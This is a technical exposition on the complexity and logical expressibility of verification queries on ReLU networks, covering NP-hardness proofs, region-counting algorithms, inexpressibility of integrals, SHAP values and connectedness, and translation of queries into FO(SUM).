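In 2025, Grohe and colleagues wrote that queries on ReLU networks are "in principle" computable in polynomial time. In January 2026, Grohe and colleagues proved that the query

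∃x ¬ F(x) = 0

is NP-hard, even for networks with one input and one output. If both statements measured the same thing, they would together prove P = NP. But the 2025 bound is polynomial in the length of a quantifier-free formula for f, while the 2026 theorem concerns time as a function of the size of the network.

The tent map g shows that these two sizes can differ exponentially. g stretches each half of the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole interval, so each further application doubles the number of pieces. After k applications, the network has 2k hidden neurons and its function has 2^k pieces. The function equals 1/2 at 2^k isolated points, so by the counting argument above, x occurs at least 2^k times in any quantifier-free formula for it. An algorithm that begins by writing out such a formula therefore takes time exponential in k before it eliminates any quantifiers.

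The formula with an extra variable for each neuron stays short, but its additional quantifiers make it harder to evaluate. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, use one equation per neuron, such as h₃ = ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂), to decide whether some input and its output satisfy given linear conditions. Once we choose which neurons are active, every equation becomes linear, and linear programming finds a solution or shows that there is none for that choice. For the tent map applied twenty times, the 40 neurons allow 2⁴⁰ choices, about a trillion, although only about a million of them can actually occur. If the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, so does the number of choices, and the procedure takes polynomial time.

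A correct choice of active neurons is also a short certificate, so the problem is in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, using the input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument doesn't show that, whenever a suitable input exists, one can be written with polynomially many digits. They close the gap with the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length.

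The same substitution works for every linear query. Each neuron has exactly one value at each input, so its variable can go in the innermost block of quantifiers, whether that block is "there exists" or "for all". The number of blocks stays the same, so by Sontag's theorem, each fixed linear query is at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, for networks of any depth. For example, deciding whether a nearest counterfactual exists is a level 2 problem. The doubly exponential growth of the general theory therefore doesn't explain why deep networks are hard to query. If P = NP, every fixed linear query has a polynomial-time algorithm.

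### A truth assignment in the digits of one number

The 2026 proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. An instance consists of clauses such as X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to X₁, …, Xₙ satisfies all the clauses. Grohe and colleagues convert the clauses into a one-input network whose output is nonzero for some input exactly if such an assignment exists.

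A number between 0 and 1 with n binary digits encodes an assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For n = 3, the number 5/8 is 0.101 in binary, so it makes X₁ and X₃ true and X₂ false.

The first part of the network recovers the digits. Its building block is the example network f, which sends everything up to 0 to 0 and everything from 1 on to 1. The first digit is

a₁ = f((2x − 1) · 2^(n−1) + 1).

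If the first digit is 1, 2x − 1 is at least 0, so the input to f is at least 1 and f returns 1. If the first digit is 0, x is at most 1/2 − 1/2^n, so the input to f is at most 0 and f returns 0. The remaining digits are those of 2x − a₁, which the network processes the same way with 2^(n−2) as the multiplier, and so on. For x = 5/8, the inputs to f are 2, 0 and 1, so the digits are 1, 0 and 1.

The second part evaluates the clauses. It computes "not a" as 1 − a, "or" as a maximum and "and" as a minimum. The resulting score is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise.

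So far this covers only inputs with n binary digits, but the quantifier ranges over all real numbers. Between two such inputs, the recovered "digits" can be fractions, so even contradictory clauses can have a positive score. If one clause requires X₁ and another requires ¬X₁, the score is the minimum of a₁ and 1 − a₁, which is 1/2 at a₁ = 1/2.

However, the score of an unsatisfiable set of clauses never exceeds 1/2. If we round every value above 1/2 to true and all others to false, some clause is false, so each of its three parts is false. A part that rounds to false has a value of at most 1/2, so the clause does too, and the score is the minimum over all clauses. The network therefore ends with one more neuron, which computes ReLU(2s − 1) from the score s. The output is 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies the clauses, and 1 at the number that encodes a satisfying assignment if there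 is one.

The number of neurons is polynomial in the number of variables and clauses, and the largest weights need only about n binary digits. A fast algorithm for deciding ∃x ¬ F(x) = 0 would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The depth must grow with n because the network extracts the digits one at a time.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives another proof for networks with one input, in which the digits of the input in a larger base encode which variables are true. The paper also shows that estimating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, because even a crude estimate would distinguish a largest output of 0 from a positive one. The same holds for the Lipschitz constant. Allowing a tolerance, like the one that makes queries on sigmoid networks decidable, does not make the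 problem easier either. The output in the 3-SAT construction either stays at 0 or reaches 1, so an answer with a tolerance of 0.1 would still settle whether the clauses are satisfiable.

A query with more quantifiers does not always need more computation. The query ∀y ∃x F(x) = y is true when the network can output every real number. It has two blocks of quantifiers, but Froese and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for networks of any depth with one input. A continuous piecewise linear function of one input takes every real value if and only if it tends to plus infinity on one side and minus infinity on the other. One can check this by setting all biases to 0 and running the network on 1 and −1. The two outputs must have opposite signs. With two inputs, the query is NP-hard.

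### Many inputs and few layers

Earlier hardness proofs needed much less depth, but they let the number of inputs grow. Katz and colleagues also reduced 3-SAT to a question about ReLU networks, with one input for each Boolean variable. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in how the proof represents true and false by real numbers. They then proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number. According to Grohe and colleagues, Wurm proved that testing whether a network always outputs 0 is also hard when the number of inputs is not limited.

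*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives a particularly simple construction. It starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether the graph's vertices can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i and adds up w · |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between i and j. One hidden layer is enough, because |xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ).

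If the inputs are 1 for one group of vertices and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. For example, suppose the edges of a triangle have weights 2 between a and b, −1 between b and c, and −3 between a and c. Setting b to 1 and the others to 0 gives 2 − 1 = 1, so separating b from the rest is a solution. Conversely, suppose the output is positive at some input. Any threshold on the number line splits the vertices into those with smaller values and those with larger ones, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate i from j. The output is therefore the total weight between the two groups, integrated over all thresholds, so at least one threshold must give a positive weight.

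The query ∃x F(x) > 0 is therefore NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Its negation, ∀x F(x) ≤ 0, is about the simplest universal query. The problem remains NP-hard when the inputs are restricted to a small box. Halving all inputs of this network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Changing the biases moves the origin to any point of the box.

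For the same networks, evaluating ∃x ¬ F(x) = 0 takes only polynomial time. Each hidden neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so an algorithm can check each hyperplane separately for bends that remain. If all bends cancel, the function is affine and easy to compare with 0. With a second hidden layer, testing for a nonzero output becomes as hard as testing for a positive one, because ReLU(F(x)) is nonzero exactly where F(x) is positive.

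### Depth and inputs together

The two sources of difficulty combine in the running time of an algorithm that Froese and colleagues describe. The algorithm lists the regions on which the network is affine, layer by layer, and solves linear programs on each. With d inputs, n neurons in a hidden layer divide the input space into at most about n^d regions. The next layer can divide each of these again, so L hidden layers give at most about n^(L·d) regions. The running time is this number times a polynomial in the size of the network.

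The tent map applied twenty times has n = 2, L = 20 and d = 1, so the formula gives 2²⁰, the number of pieces counted above. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it gives 10⁴ with two inputs, 10²⁰ with ten and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ with the 784 pixels of a small image. If depth and the number of inputs are both fixed, the time is polynomial in the size of the network, which agrees with the 2025 statement. At fixed depth, one can also use FO(SUM) queries to answer linear questions in polynomial time.

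Froese and colleagues prove that the running time of any algorithm must include a power of n that grows with d, so the dependence on d cannot be confined to a separate factor such as 2^d. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. It uses the problem of finding k vertices, one of each colour and all connected to each other, in a graph whose vertices have k colours. Known algorithms for this problem take roughly N^k time on a graph with N vertices, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and under the hypothesis no algorithm can reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor.

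The network for this problem has one input per colour and a single hidden layer. Every vertex gets a number so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. For each colour, the network adds a spike of height 1 wherever that colour's input equals the number of a vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, it adds another spike wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum for an edge. These sums are all different, so each identifies a single edge. With three colours, the output reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if three suitable vertices exist, and is at most 5 otherwise. Since the number of inputs equals the number of colours, the exponent for networks also has to grow in proportion to d. A version of the digit construction shows that it has to grow with the depth too, even for one input. Listing all regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case, although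 an exponent of, say, d/2 for one hidden layer may still be possible.

### Trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm is slow on some networks, but an algorithm could still be fast on all the networks people train. The theorems also concern how running time grows with network size, so they do not rule out an algorithm that handles every thousand-neuron network in a minute.

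The one-input networks in the proofs are very different from trained ones. If some assignments satisfy the clauses and others do not, two neighbouring n-digit binary numbers have outputs 1 and 0, so the function has a slope of at least 2^n somewhere. For 300 variables, that is more than 10⁹⁰. By contrast, a one-input network with a known Lipschitz bound of 1,000 can be checked on the interval from 0 to 1, up to a tolerance of 0.1, with only 5,000 evenly spaced tests.

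This no longer helps when there are many inputs. Small and sparse weights do not guarantee an easy problem either, because the hard one-hidden-layer networks constructed by Froese and colleagues have only a few nonzero weights of moderate size per hidden neuron. A small number of regions would be a better guarantee, but the paper leaves open which natural assumptions would ensure this and whether trained networks satisfy them.

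*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, gives some evidence on the number of regions. It proves that the average number of patterns of active neurons in a randomly initialised network is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. The bound does not depend on depth, and in the paper's experiments the count stayed near it during training. A typical network with one input and 40 neurons would then have about 40 regions rather than a million. For 784 inputs, however, the bound is far too large to be useful. The difficulty of checking trained networks with that many inputs has to be measured by running solvers on them.

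Another option is to train networks that are easy to query. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the function convex. Froese and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of such a network in polynomial time for the Manhattan distance. For the max norm, the time is 2^d times a polynomial, so ten features require 1,024 linear programs. This restriction on the weights is severe, because even the ramp of the example network is not convex.

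## Properties the language cannot express

Every query so far had a formula, and the difficulty was in evaluating it. Other questions about a network cannot be expressed by any formula in FO(R, F). Some are about how the network is built, not the function it computes. Others must apply to networks with different numbers of inputs. The rest, including averages, probabilities and Shapley values, are about the function but require summing an unlimited number of quantities.

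### Neurons and numbers of inputs

Grohe and colleagues give two examples of questions about how a network is built: whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, and which neurons are useless, meaning that removing one changes the output on a given input by less than some ε. No formula expresses either question, because neither is model-agnostic. Adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are all 0 leaves the function unchanged but increases the number of neurons, and the added neurons are useless.

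The language has no variable that ranges over neurons, so searching a whole network for a neuron that can be removed with little effect takes a separate query for each one. A user who already suspects a particular neuron can test it with a single query. If F is the network's function and G is its function without that neuron, then ∀x |F(x) − G(x)| < ε expresses that removing the neuron changes the output by less than ε on every input.

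The number of inputs is a smaller obstacle. The symbol F has a fixed number m of places, so even "the output is never negative" needs one formula for networks with three inputs and another for networks with four. A program can write out these formulas, and they usually stay short. For example, suppose we want to know whether keeping at most five of an applicant's features a₁, …, a_m guarantees a score of at least 0.9, whatever values the others take. Listing all sets of five features would make the formula very long, but we can let a variable sᵢ be 1 if feature i stays fixed and 0 if it may change:

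∃s₁ … ∃s_m ((s₁ = 0 ∨ s₁ = 1) ∧ … ∧ (s_m = 0 ∨ s_m = 1) ∧ s₁ + … + s_m ≤ 5 ∧ ∀y ((s₁ = 1 → y₁ = a₁) ∧ … ∧ (s_m = 1 → y_m = a_m) → F(y) ≥ 0.9)).

This formula is linear, and its length is proportional to m. Some query languages for models with yes-or-no features avoid the limit because their variables stand for inputs of any length.

### The integral of F

Grohe and colleagues proved that no sentence of FO(R, F) expresses that a piecewise linear function of one input has integral zero from 0 to 1. Their proof shows that such a sentence would let us compare the sizes of two finite sets, which first-order logic over the reals cannot do.

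Suppose first that formulas contain no arithmetic but can use the order symbol and two symbols S₁ and S₂ for finite sets of numbers, and that their quantifiers range only over the elements of those sets. To show that no such formula expresses "S₁ and S₂ have the same size", logicians use a game played on two ordered collections by a spoiler and a duplicator. In each round the spoiler picks an element of either collection, and the duplicator picks one from the other. The duplicator wins if, after the last round, the elements picked from one collection are in the same order as their counterparts and agree with them on membership in S₁ and S₂. If the duplicator can always win a game of q rounds, no sentence with quantifiers nested at most q deep is true of one collection and false of the other.

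In a three-round game on collections of eight and seven elements, the spoiler might pick the fourth of the eight, which has three elements below it and four above. The duplicator then picks the fourth of the seven, which has three below and three above. If the spoiler next picks the second of the upper four, leaving one of them below it and two above, the duplicator picks the middle of the upper three, leaving one on each side. With one round left, each nonempty gap in one collection corresponds to a nonempty gap in the other, so the duplicator wins. The same strategy wins a q-round game on any two collections with at least 2^q − 1 elements each.

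Suppose that all of S₁ comes before all of S₂ in two collections. In the first, both sets have seven elements, and in the second, S₁ has seven and S₂ has eight. The duplicator wins the three-round game by playing separately on each set, so no sentence with three nested quantifiers expresses that the sizes are equal. Larger sets give the same result for sentences with more nested quantifiers.

### Why arithmetic does not help

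A formula of FO(R, S₁, S₂) can also add and multiply the elements, and its quantifiers range over all real numbers. A question about finite sets is order-generic if its answer stays the same when we move the elements along the number line without changing their order. The collapse theorem for constraint queries states that if a formula of FO(R, S₁, S₂) expresses an order-generic question, so does a formula with only the order symbol and quantifiers over the elements. Comparing sizes is order-generic, because moving elements does not change how many there are.

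One of the proof's two steps replaces quantifiers over all real numbers with quantifiers over elements of the sets. An example is the sentence "some number z lies above every element of S₁ and below every element of S₂". The comparisons change only when z meets an element, so we can test the midpoint of each gap between neighbouring elements, one number below them all and one above. These test points have the form (u + v)/2, u − 1 or u + 1, where u and v are elements, so quantifiers over elements suffice. If the formula compares z with 2u − v or another sum, the comparisons change at those numbers instead, and the same method works. With products, they change at roots of polynomials. Libkin proves this step for every o-minimal structure with quantifier elimination, where o-minimal means that each definable set of numbers is a finite union of intervals and points. The proof relies on a bound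 on the number of intervals that depends only on the formula, not on the values of its parameters.

The other step removes the remaining arithmetic. For example, if all elements are powers of ten, then x + y < z is true exactly when x < z and y < z, so the order alone determines whether it holds. Because the question is order-generic, we can replace the elements of any finite set with powers of ten in the same order without changing the answer. In general, Ramsey's theorem gives, for any arithmetic condition, an infinite set of numbers on which the truth of the condition depends only on the order of the numbers substituted into it.

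Libkin's *Query Languages with Arithmetic and Constraint Databases* traces the theorem to several groups in the 1990s. Jan Paredaens, Jan Van den Bussche and Dirk Van Gucht removed the quantifiers over the reals for linear formulas, and Michael Benedikt and Libkin did so for o-minimal structures.

The theorem fails over the natural numbers, where a single number can encode a finite set as a product of primes. For example, 10 encodes {1, 3} because it is the product of the first and third primes, 2 and 5. A quantifier over numbers then works like a quantifier over finite sets, and formulas can express every computable property of finite sets. The digits of a real number could hold as much information, but a fixed formula can extract only a limited number of them, because extracting arbitrarily many would define sets with too many intervals.

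Decidability does not guarantee the collapse. *Embedded Finite Models Beyond Restricted Quantifier Collapse* (Benedikt and Hrushovski, 2023) shows that it fails for the decidable theory of finite fields, because formulas there can code computations. The collapse does hold for the real numbers with e^x, because they are o-minimal, so adding the exponential function to the query language would not make the integral expressible.

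### A tooth for each element

The remaining step is to turn two finite sets into a function. Let S₁ and S₂ be disjoint and rescaled so that every element lies strictly between 0 and 1. The function is 0 except for a triangular tooth at each element, rising to 1 for elements of S₁ and falling to −1 for elements of S₂. All teeth have the same width w, half the smallest distance between neighbouring elements or between an element and an end of the interval, so they don't overlap.

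For example, let S₁ = {0.2, 0.3, 0.7} and S₂ = {0.4, 0.6, 0.8}. The smallest distance is 0.1, so w = 0.05. The graph is 0 until 0.175, rises to 1 at 0.2 and returns to 0 at 0.225. The same upward tooth appears at 0.3 and 0.7, and downward teeth appear at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each tooth has an area of 0.025, so the three above the axis cancel the three below and the integral is 0. If we remove 0.8 from S₂, the integral becomes 0.025. In general, the integral is (|S₁| − |S₂|) · w/2, where |S₁| and |S₂| are the numbers of elements, so it is 0 exactly when the sets have the same size.

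A formula of FO(R, S₁, S₂) defines this function. For instance, when x is within w/2 of an element s of S₁, the value y satisfies y · w = w − 2|x − s|. Suppose some sentence of FO(R, F) expressed that the integral is 0. Replacing F with the definition of the sawtooth would give a sentence of FO(R, S₁, S₂) that is true exactly when the two sets have the same size. By the collapse theorem, a sentence with only the order symbol and quantifiers over elements would then express the same property, but the game shows that no such sentence exists.

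The sawtooth is an easy function. A network with one input and one hidden layer computes it, and anyone with its weights can add up the areas. The theorem therefore concerns the language and not the amount of computation. It also depends on the number of teeth having no limit. For functions with at most k pieces between 0 and 1, a formula does exist:

∃b₀ … ∃b_k (0 = b₀ ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_k = 1 ∧ "F is affine between neighbouring b's" ∧ (F(b₀) + F(b₁)) · (b₁ − b₀) + … + (F(b_{k−1}) + F(b_k)) · (b_k − b_{k−1}) = 0).

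The part in quotation marks stands for the midpoint condition for a straight line, applied to each interval. The sum is twice the area under the graph. This formula works for a small network, but a larger network needs a longer one.

### Averages and probabilities

If inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the integral of F is the average output, so no formula can express that the average output equals a given number. The same proof rules out "the average output is above 0.5", because first-order logic with an ordering also cannot express which of two sets is larger.

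Among fairness properties, the language can express equal treatment with a short universal formula, but it cannot express equal average scores for two groups, because a network might compute the sawtooth for one group and 0 for the other.

The language also cannot express probabilities of error. Suppose a positive output is an error. The sawtooth is positive on a total length of w · |S₁| and negative on w · |S₂|. If we add a small upward bump on the left half of every flat stretch, the output is positive on more than half of the interval exactly when S₁ is the larger set. Therefore no formula expresses "the network errs on more than half of all inputs". The same holds for a threshold of 1%, because we can squeeze this graph into the interval from 0 to 0.02 and set the output to 0 elsewhere. The language can express "the network never errs", as ∀x F(x) ≤ 0.

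Even when the test set S is finite, the collapse theorem implies that no single formula of FO(R, F, S) can express, for every size of S, that the network is right on more than half of the cases.

Libkin proves that, for any error below 1/2, no formula approximates the average of every finite set of numbers between 0 and 1 to within that error. An error of 1/2 is trivial, since the formula z = 1/2 achieves it for every set. The game shows why allowing some error does not help. A sentence with 20 nested quantifiers cannot distinguish two million elements from twenty million, but an approximate average would reveal which of two sets is larger when their sizes differ that much.

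### Shapley values

SHAP scores a feature by how much fixing it changes the expected output. Let a be the input to explain, with m features, and suppose that we fix them to their values in a one by one, in random order. The score of feature i is the average change in the expected output at the moment we fix i:

SHAP(i) = Σ_I w(I) · (E[F(x) | x agrees with a on I and on i] − E[F(x) | x agrees with a on I]),

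where w(I) = |I|! · (m − 1 − |I|)!/m!.

The sum runs over all sets I of features that do not contain i, and w(I) is the probability that exactly the features in I come before i. Each E is an expected value over the free features. When these features are independent and uniform on intervals, E is the integral of F over those intervals, divided by the product of their lengths.

Take the network f(x₁ + x₂), where f is the ramp of the example network and both features are uniform between 0 and 1, and let a = (1, 0). The expected output is 5/6 when neither feature is fixed, 1 when x₁ = 1 and 1/2 when x₂ = 0. The output at a is 1. Each feature comes first with probability 1/2, so

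SHAP(1) = ½ · (1 − 5/6) + ½ · (1 − 1/2) = 1/3,

SHAP(2) = ½ · (1/2 − 5/6) + ½ · (1 − 1) = −1/6.

The two scores add up to 1/6, the difference between the output at a and the expected output.

With a single feature, the definition reduces to SHAP(1) = F(a) − E[F(x)]. The sawtooth is 0 at a = 0, so its score there is the negative of its integral. A formula that returned SHAP scores would therefore determine whether the integral is 0, which no formula can do. This is why Grohe and colleagues exclude the Shapley value from their list of expressible tasks.

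The proof requires features that vary continuously. If every feature has finitely many fixed values with fixed probabilities, each expectation is a finite weighted sum of values of F, and SHAP has a linear formula. SHAP software commonly replaces the expectation with an average over a sample of reference inputs. This version also has a linear formula if the sample size is fixed, but the formula is long. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets of features to fix, so with 100 reference applicants the formula contains about 100,000 values of F.

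### Connected regions

Suppose a bank accepts every applicant with a score of at least 0.9. The accepted applicants may form a single connected region or several separate ones. If there are several, any gradual change from an applicant in one region to an applicant in another passes through applicants the bank would reject.

With one feature, a connected region is an interval, and a universal query expresses this:

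∀x ∀y ∀z (x < y ∧ y < z ∧ F(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ F(z) ≥ 0.9 → F(y) ≥ 0.9).

No formula exists for two or more features. Libkin derives this, too, from the comparison of sizes. In a slightly simplified version of the construction, we mark the elements of a finite set A of positive numbers as heights on the vertical axis and those of another such set B as positions on the horizontal axis. Lines at these heights and positions, together with the two axes, form a grid with one row for each element of A and one column for each element of B. We draw only the bottom and top edges of the grid and, in every cell, the diagonal from lower left to upper right. The diagonals join into chains that climb one row per column. If there are at least as many columns as rows, a chain from the bottom edge reaches the top edge and the whole drawing is connected. Otherwise the two edges lie in separate parts. The drawing is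 therefore connected exactly when B has at least as many elements as A.

A ReLU network can have this drawing as its decision region. Let F(x) be 0.9 minus the max-norm distance from x to the nearest drawn line. F is piecewise linear, and it is at least 0.9 only on the lines. A formula for connectedness would therefore compare the sizes of A and B. Adding features that do not affect the output extends the argument to any larger number of inputs.

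Libkin also gives a proof without counting. It considers sentences of FO(R, S) about a closed region S in the plane whose truth does not change when we stretch or bend the plane. Their truth depends only on how many points have each kind of immediate surroundings. One square and two separate squares both have infinitely many interior points, infinitely many boundary points, and no other kinds, so such a sentence cannot distinguish them, although only the single square is connected. On a line, such a sentence can distinguish one interval from two, because one interval has two endpoints and two intervals have four.

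### Adding what is missing

In *Reachability and Connectivity Queries in Constraint Databases* (2003), Benedikt, Grohe and colleagues study query languages for maps and other regions. These languages cannot express whether a region is connected or whether a path inside it links two points. The paper shows that we can add any topological property to the linear or the polynomial language and still get every answer in closed form. If we add a test for connectedness, fixed queries still take polynomial time in the size of the stored formulas.

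A region defined by a formula takes only finitely many shapes, up to stretching and bending, as its parameters vary. For example, the graph of a two-input function F might consist of two hills, 1 and 0.8 high, joined by a pass at height 0.5. The inputs with F(x) ≥ c form one region when c ≤ 0.5, two when 0.5 < c ≤ 0.8, and one again when 0.8 < c ≤ 1. The thresholds that give a connected region therefore form two intervals, which a formula can describe. Benedikt and colleagues also define a logic for describing paths through regions, which keeps both closed form and polynomial time.

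A query with integrals can have an answer that the language cannot express without them. In the linear language, if F(x) = x, the integral of F from 0 to c is c²/2, which no linear formula describes. In the full language, the integral of 1/t from 1 to y is the natural logarithm of y. We can use it to define e^x, so an algorithm that decided every sentence with integrals would also solve Tarski's exponential function problem.

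Vianu's review *Exact and Approximate Aggregation in Constraint Query* (2000) lists three responses to this difficulty: approximating the results, allowing a wider class of constraints in answers, and restricting where a query may apply the new operators. The restriction works well for ReLU networks. *Aggregate operators in constraint query languages* (2002) introduces a language that can sum over finite sets that a query returns and compute the volumes of regions with linear boundaries. For a piecewise linear function of one input, a formula defines the points where the slope changes, and the integral is a sum of areas between neighbouring points.

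Sums over finite sets also preserve closed form. Once we replace F by the definition of a particular semialgebraic function f, the finite sets that a given formula defines as its parameters vary all have at most K elements, for some K. An ordinary formula can then list the elements and add them. K depends on f, so no single formula of FO(R, F) does this for all functions.

### Questions that combine "every" and "on average"

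The language cannot express much of what people ask about models. This includes accuracy, average error and differences between groups, which are the usual ways to evaluate a model, and SHAP, which is among the most widely used explanation methods. If Marques-Silva's objections to SHAP are right, its absence matters less, but those objections do not apply to accuracy.

However, sampling can estimate much of what the language cannot express. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 random inputs is within 0.02 of the true average with a probability above 99.9%, whatever the number of features. Sampling also works without access to the weights, and with applicants drawn from real data, whose distribution has no known formula. Samples cannot confirm universal queries, so sampling and first-order queries complement each other for many purposes.

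Neither sampling nor FO(R, F) is enough for a question that involves both SHAP scores and a search over all applicants, such as whether age has a higher SHAP score than every other feature for any applicant. Sampling can estimate one applicant's scores but may miss the applicants for whom age scores highest, and FO(R, F) can quantify over all applicants but cannot express their exact scores. A regulator who accepts scores computed from 100 fixed reference applicants could ask this question in the linear fragment, but F would appear in the formula about 100,000 times for 10 features and about 100 million times for 20.

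## The same questions asked of the neurons and weights

No formula of FO(R, F) expresses that a network's function has integral zero, but a language that refers to neurons and weights can describe how to calculate the integral. Grohe and colleagues used FO(SUM) as such a language. To find out how much of FO(R, F) it covers, they looked for translations, which turn every formula of one language into a formula of the other with the same answers.

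### Variables for neurons, sums over weights

FO(SUM) treats a network as a finite graph with numbers attached. Its variables stand for the network's units, including the input and output units, so its quantifiers range over a finite set. E(u, v) means a connection leads from u to v, w(u, v) is the weight of that connection, and b(u) is the bias of u. The constants in and out name the input and output units, and val is an input value that the user supplies. For a network with one input and one output, the grammar is roughly as follows, where q is any rational number.

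```
t  ::=  ⊥  |  q  |  val  |  b(u)  |  w(u, v)  |  t + t  |  t − t  |  t · t  |  t / t
        |  if φ then t else t  |  Σ(x : φ) t
φ  ::=  u = v  |  E(u, v)  |  t = t  |  t < t  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∧ φ  |  φ ∨ φ  |  φ → φ  |  ∃x φ  |  ∀x φ
```

The term Σ(x : φ) t adds up the values of t for all units x that satisfy φ. Division by zero gives ⊥ ("undefined"), and so does any calculation that involves ⊥. Erich Grädel and Yuri Gurevich introduced logics of this kind in 1998. FO(SUM) is close to SQL, which can also select rows, calculate with their entries and add up the results.

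Summation is enough to define the other usual ways of combining values. Σ(x : φ) 1 counts the units that satisfy φ, and dividing a sum by a count gives an average. Grohe defines the maximum as the average over the units whose values are at least as large as every other unit's.

The example network has four units: in, h₁, h₂ and out, where h₂ is the hidden unit with bias −1. It has seven parameters, counting four connection weights and three biases. FO(SUM) can count parameters this way, so it can express "Does the model have at least 70,000 parameters?" as a short query, which FO(R, F) cannot do.

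FO(SUM) has no symbol for the network's function, so a formula has to compute it. For one input and one hidden layer, Grohe and colleagues use the term

b(out) + Σ(x : E(in, x)) w(x, out) · ReLU(w(in, x) · val + b(x)),

where ReLU(t) abbreviates "if t > 0 then t else 0". With val = 1/2, the example network gives 0 + 1 · ReLU(1/2) − 1 · ReLU(−1/2) = 1/2. Each further hidden layer needs another sum nested inside this one, so the length of the term depends on the depth of the network but not on the number of neurons per layer.

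A small change to this term finds neurons that the network could do without. Let eval be the term above, and let eval′ be the same term with E(in, x) ∧ x ≠ z in place of E(in, x), so that the sum leaves out the neuron z. The query

E(in, z) ∧ |eval − eval′| < ε

returns every hidden neuron z whose removal changes the output on the given input by less than ε. With val = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the answer on the example network is h₂, which is inactive at that input. With val = 2, the answer is empty, because removing h₁ changes the output from 1 to −1 and removing h₂ changes it from 1 to 2.

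### The integral from the breakpoints

A hidden neuron u in a network with one input and one hidden layer switches between active and inactive at x = −b(u)/w(in, u). The function's slope can change only at these points. In the example network, these points are 0/1 = 0 for h₁ and 1/1 = 1 for h₂. Substituting them for val in the evaluation term gives the heights 0 and 1.

Two neurons mark the ends of a piece if no third neuron has a breakpoint between theirs. The area under a piece from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) is ½ · (y₁ + y₂) · (x₂ − x₁). For the piece from 0 to 1, this is ½ · (0 + 1) · (1 − 0) = 1/2. An FO(SUM) term can add these areas over all pairs of neighbouring breakpoints. For an integral from −1 to 3, the term also adds the area before the first breakpoint, which is 0, and the area after the last, which is 2, for a total of 5/2.

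When several neurons share a breakpoint, a plain sum can count the same area more than once. Suppose we replace h₂ with two copies, each connected to the output with weight −1/2. The function stays the same, but two pairs of neurons now mark the piece from 0 to 1. Grohe and colleagues therefore divide each area by the number of pairs that mark the same piece, so the two pairs here contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With this correction, the term is model-agnostic on networks with one hidden layer.

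They prove that FO(SUM) can express integrals of the functions that networks compute, for any fixed number of inputs and any fixed depth. It can therefore also express SHAP scores for independent, uniformly distributed features. In general, neither FO(SUM) nor first-order logic over the reals can express everything the other can, because only FO(SUM) can count neurons, and only first-order logic over the reals can evaluate a function when the network's depth isn't fixed in advance.

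### Every linear query has a translation

The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth. For every sentence of the linear fragment FO(R_lin, F), there is an FO(SUM) sentence that gives the same answer on all such networks. They paraphrase this as "SQL can verify neural networks". The result is surprising because the linear fragment can quantify over all real numbers, while FO(SUM) can quantify only over neurons, of which the example network has just four.

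The proof represents the relevant parts of real space by tuples of units. Take the query whether some output of the example network exceeds 1/2, with a separate variable for the output:

∃x ∃y (F(x) = y ∧ y > 1/2).

The network's three pieces lie on the lines y = 0, y = x and y = 1. FO(SUM) can identify the sloping piece by the pair (h₁, h₂) and calculate its slope and height from the weights. The query adds a fourth line, y = 1/2, which corresponds to no neuron. Because the query contains only finitely many numbers, strings of the two units in and out can label the lines it adds.

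These four lines determine a cell decomposition of the plane. The line y = x meets the other three at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which divides the x-axis into three points and four intervals. Above each interval, the lines are separate and form nine cells, four on the lines and five between or outside them. Above each point, two lines meet, which leaves seven cells. The plane therefore has 4 · 9 + 3 · 7 = 57 cells. Each cell's label consists of the part of the x-axis below it and the lines that bound it. Since a pair of lines defines each of the three points on the x-axis and a tuple of units defines each line, a tuple of units defines every cell.

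FO(SUM) also has to find the order of the lines above each interval, which it can do by comparing their heights at the ends of the interval. Above the interval from 1/2 to 1, for example, y = x and y = 1/2 are equally high at the left end, and y = x is higher at the right end, so it is higher throughout.

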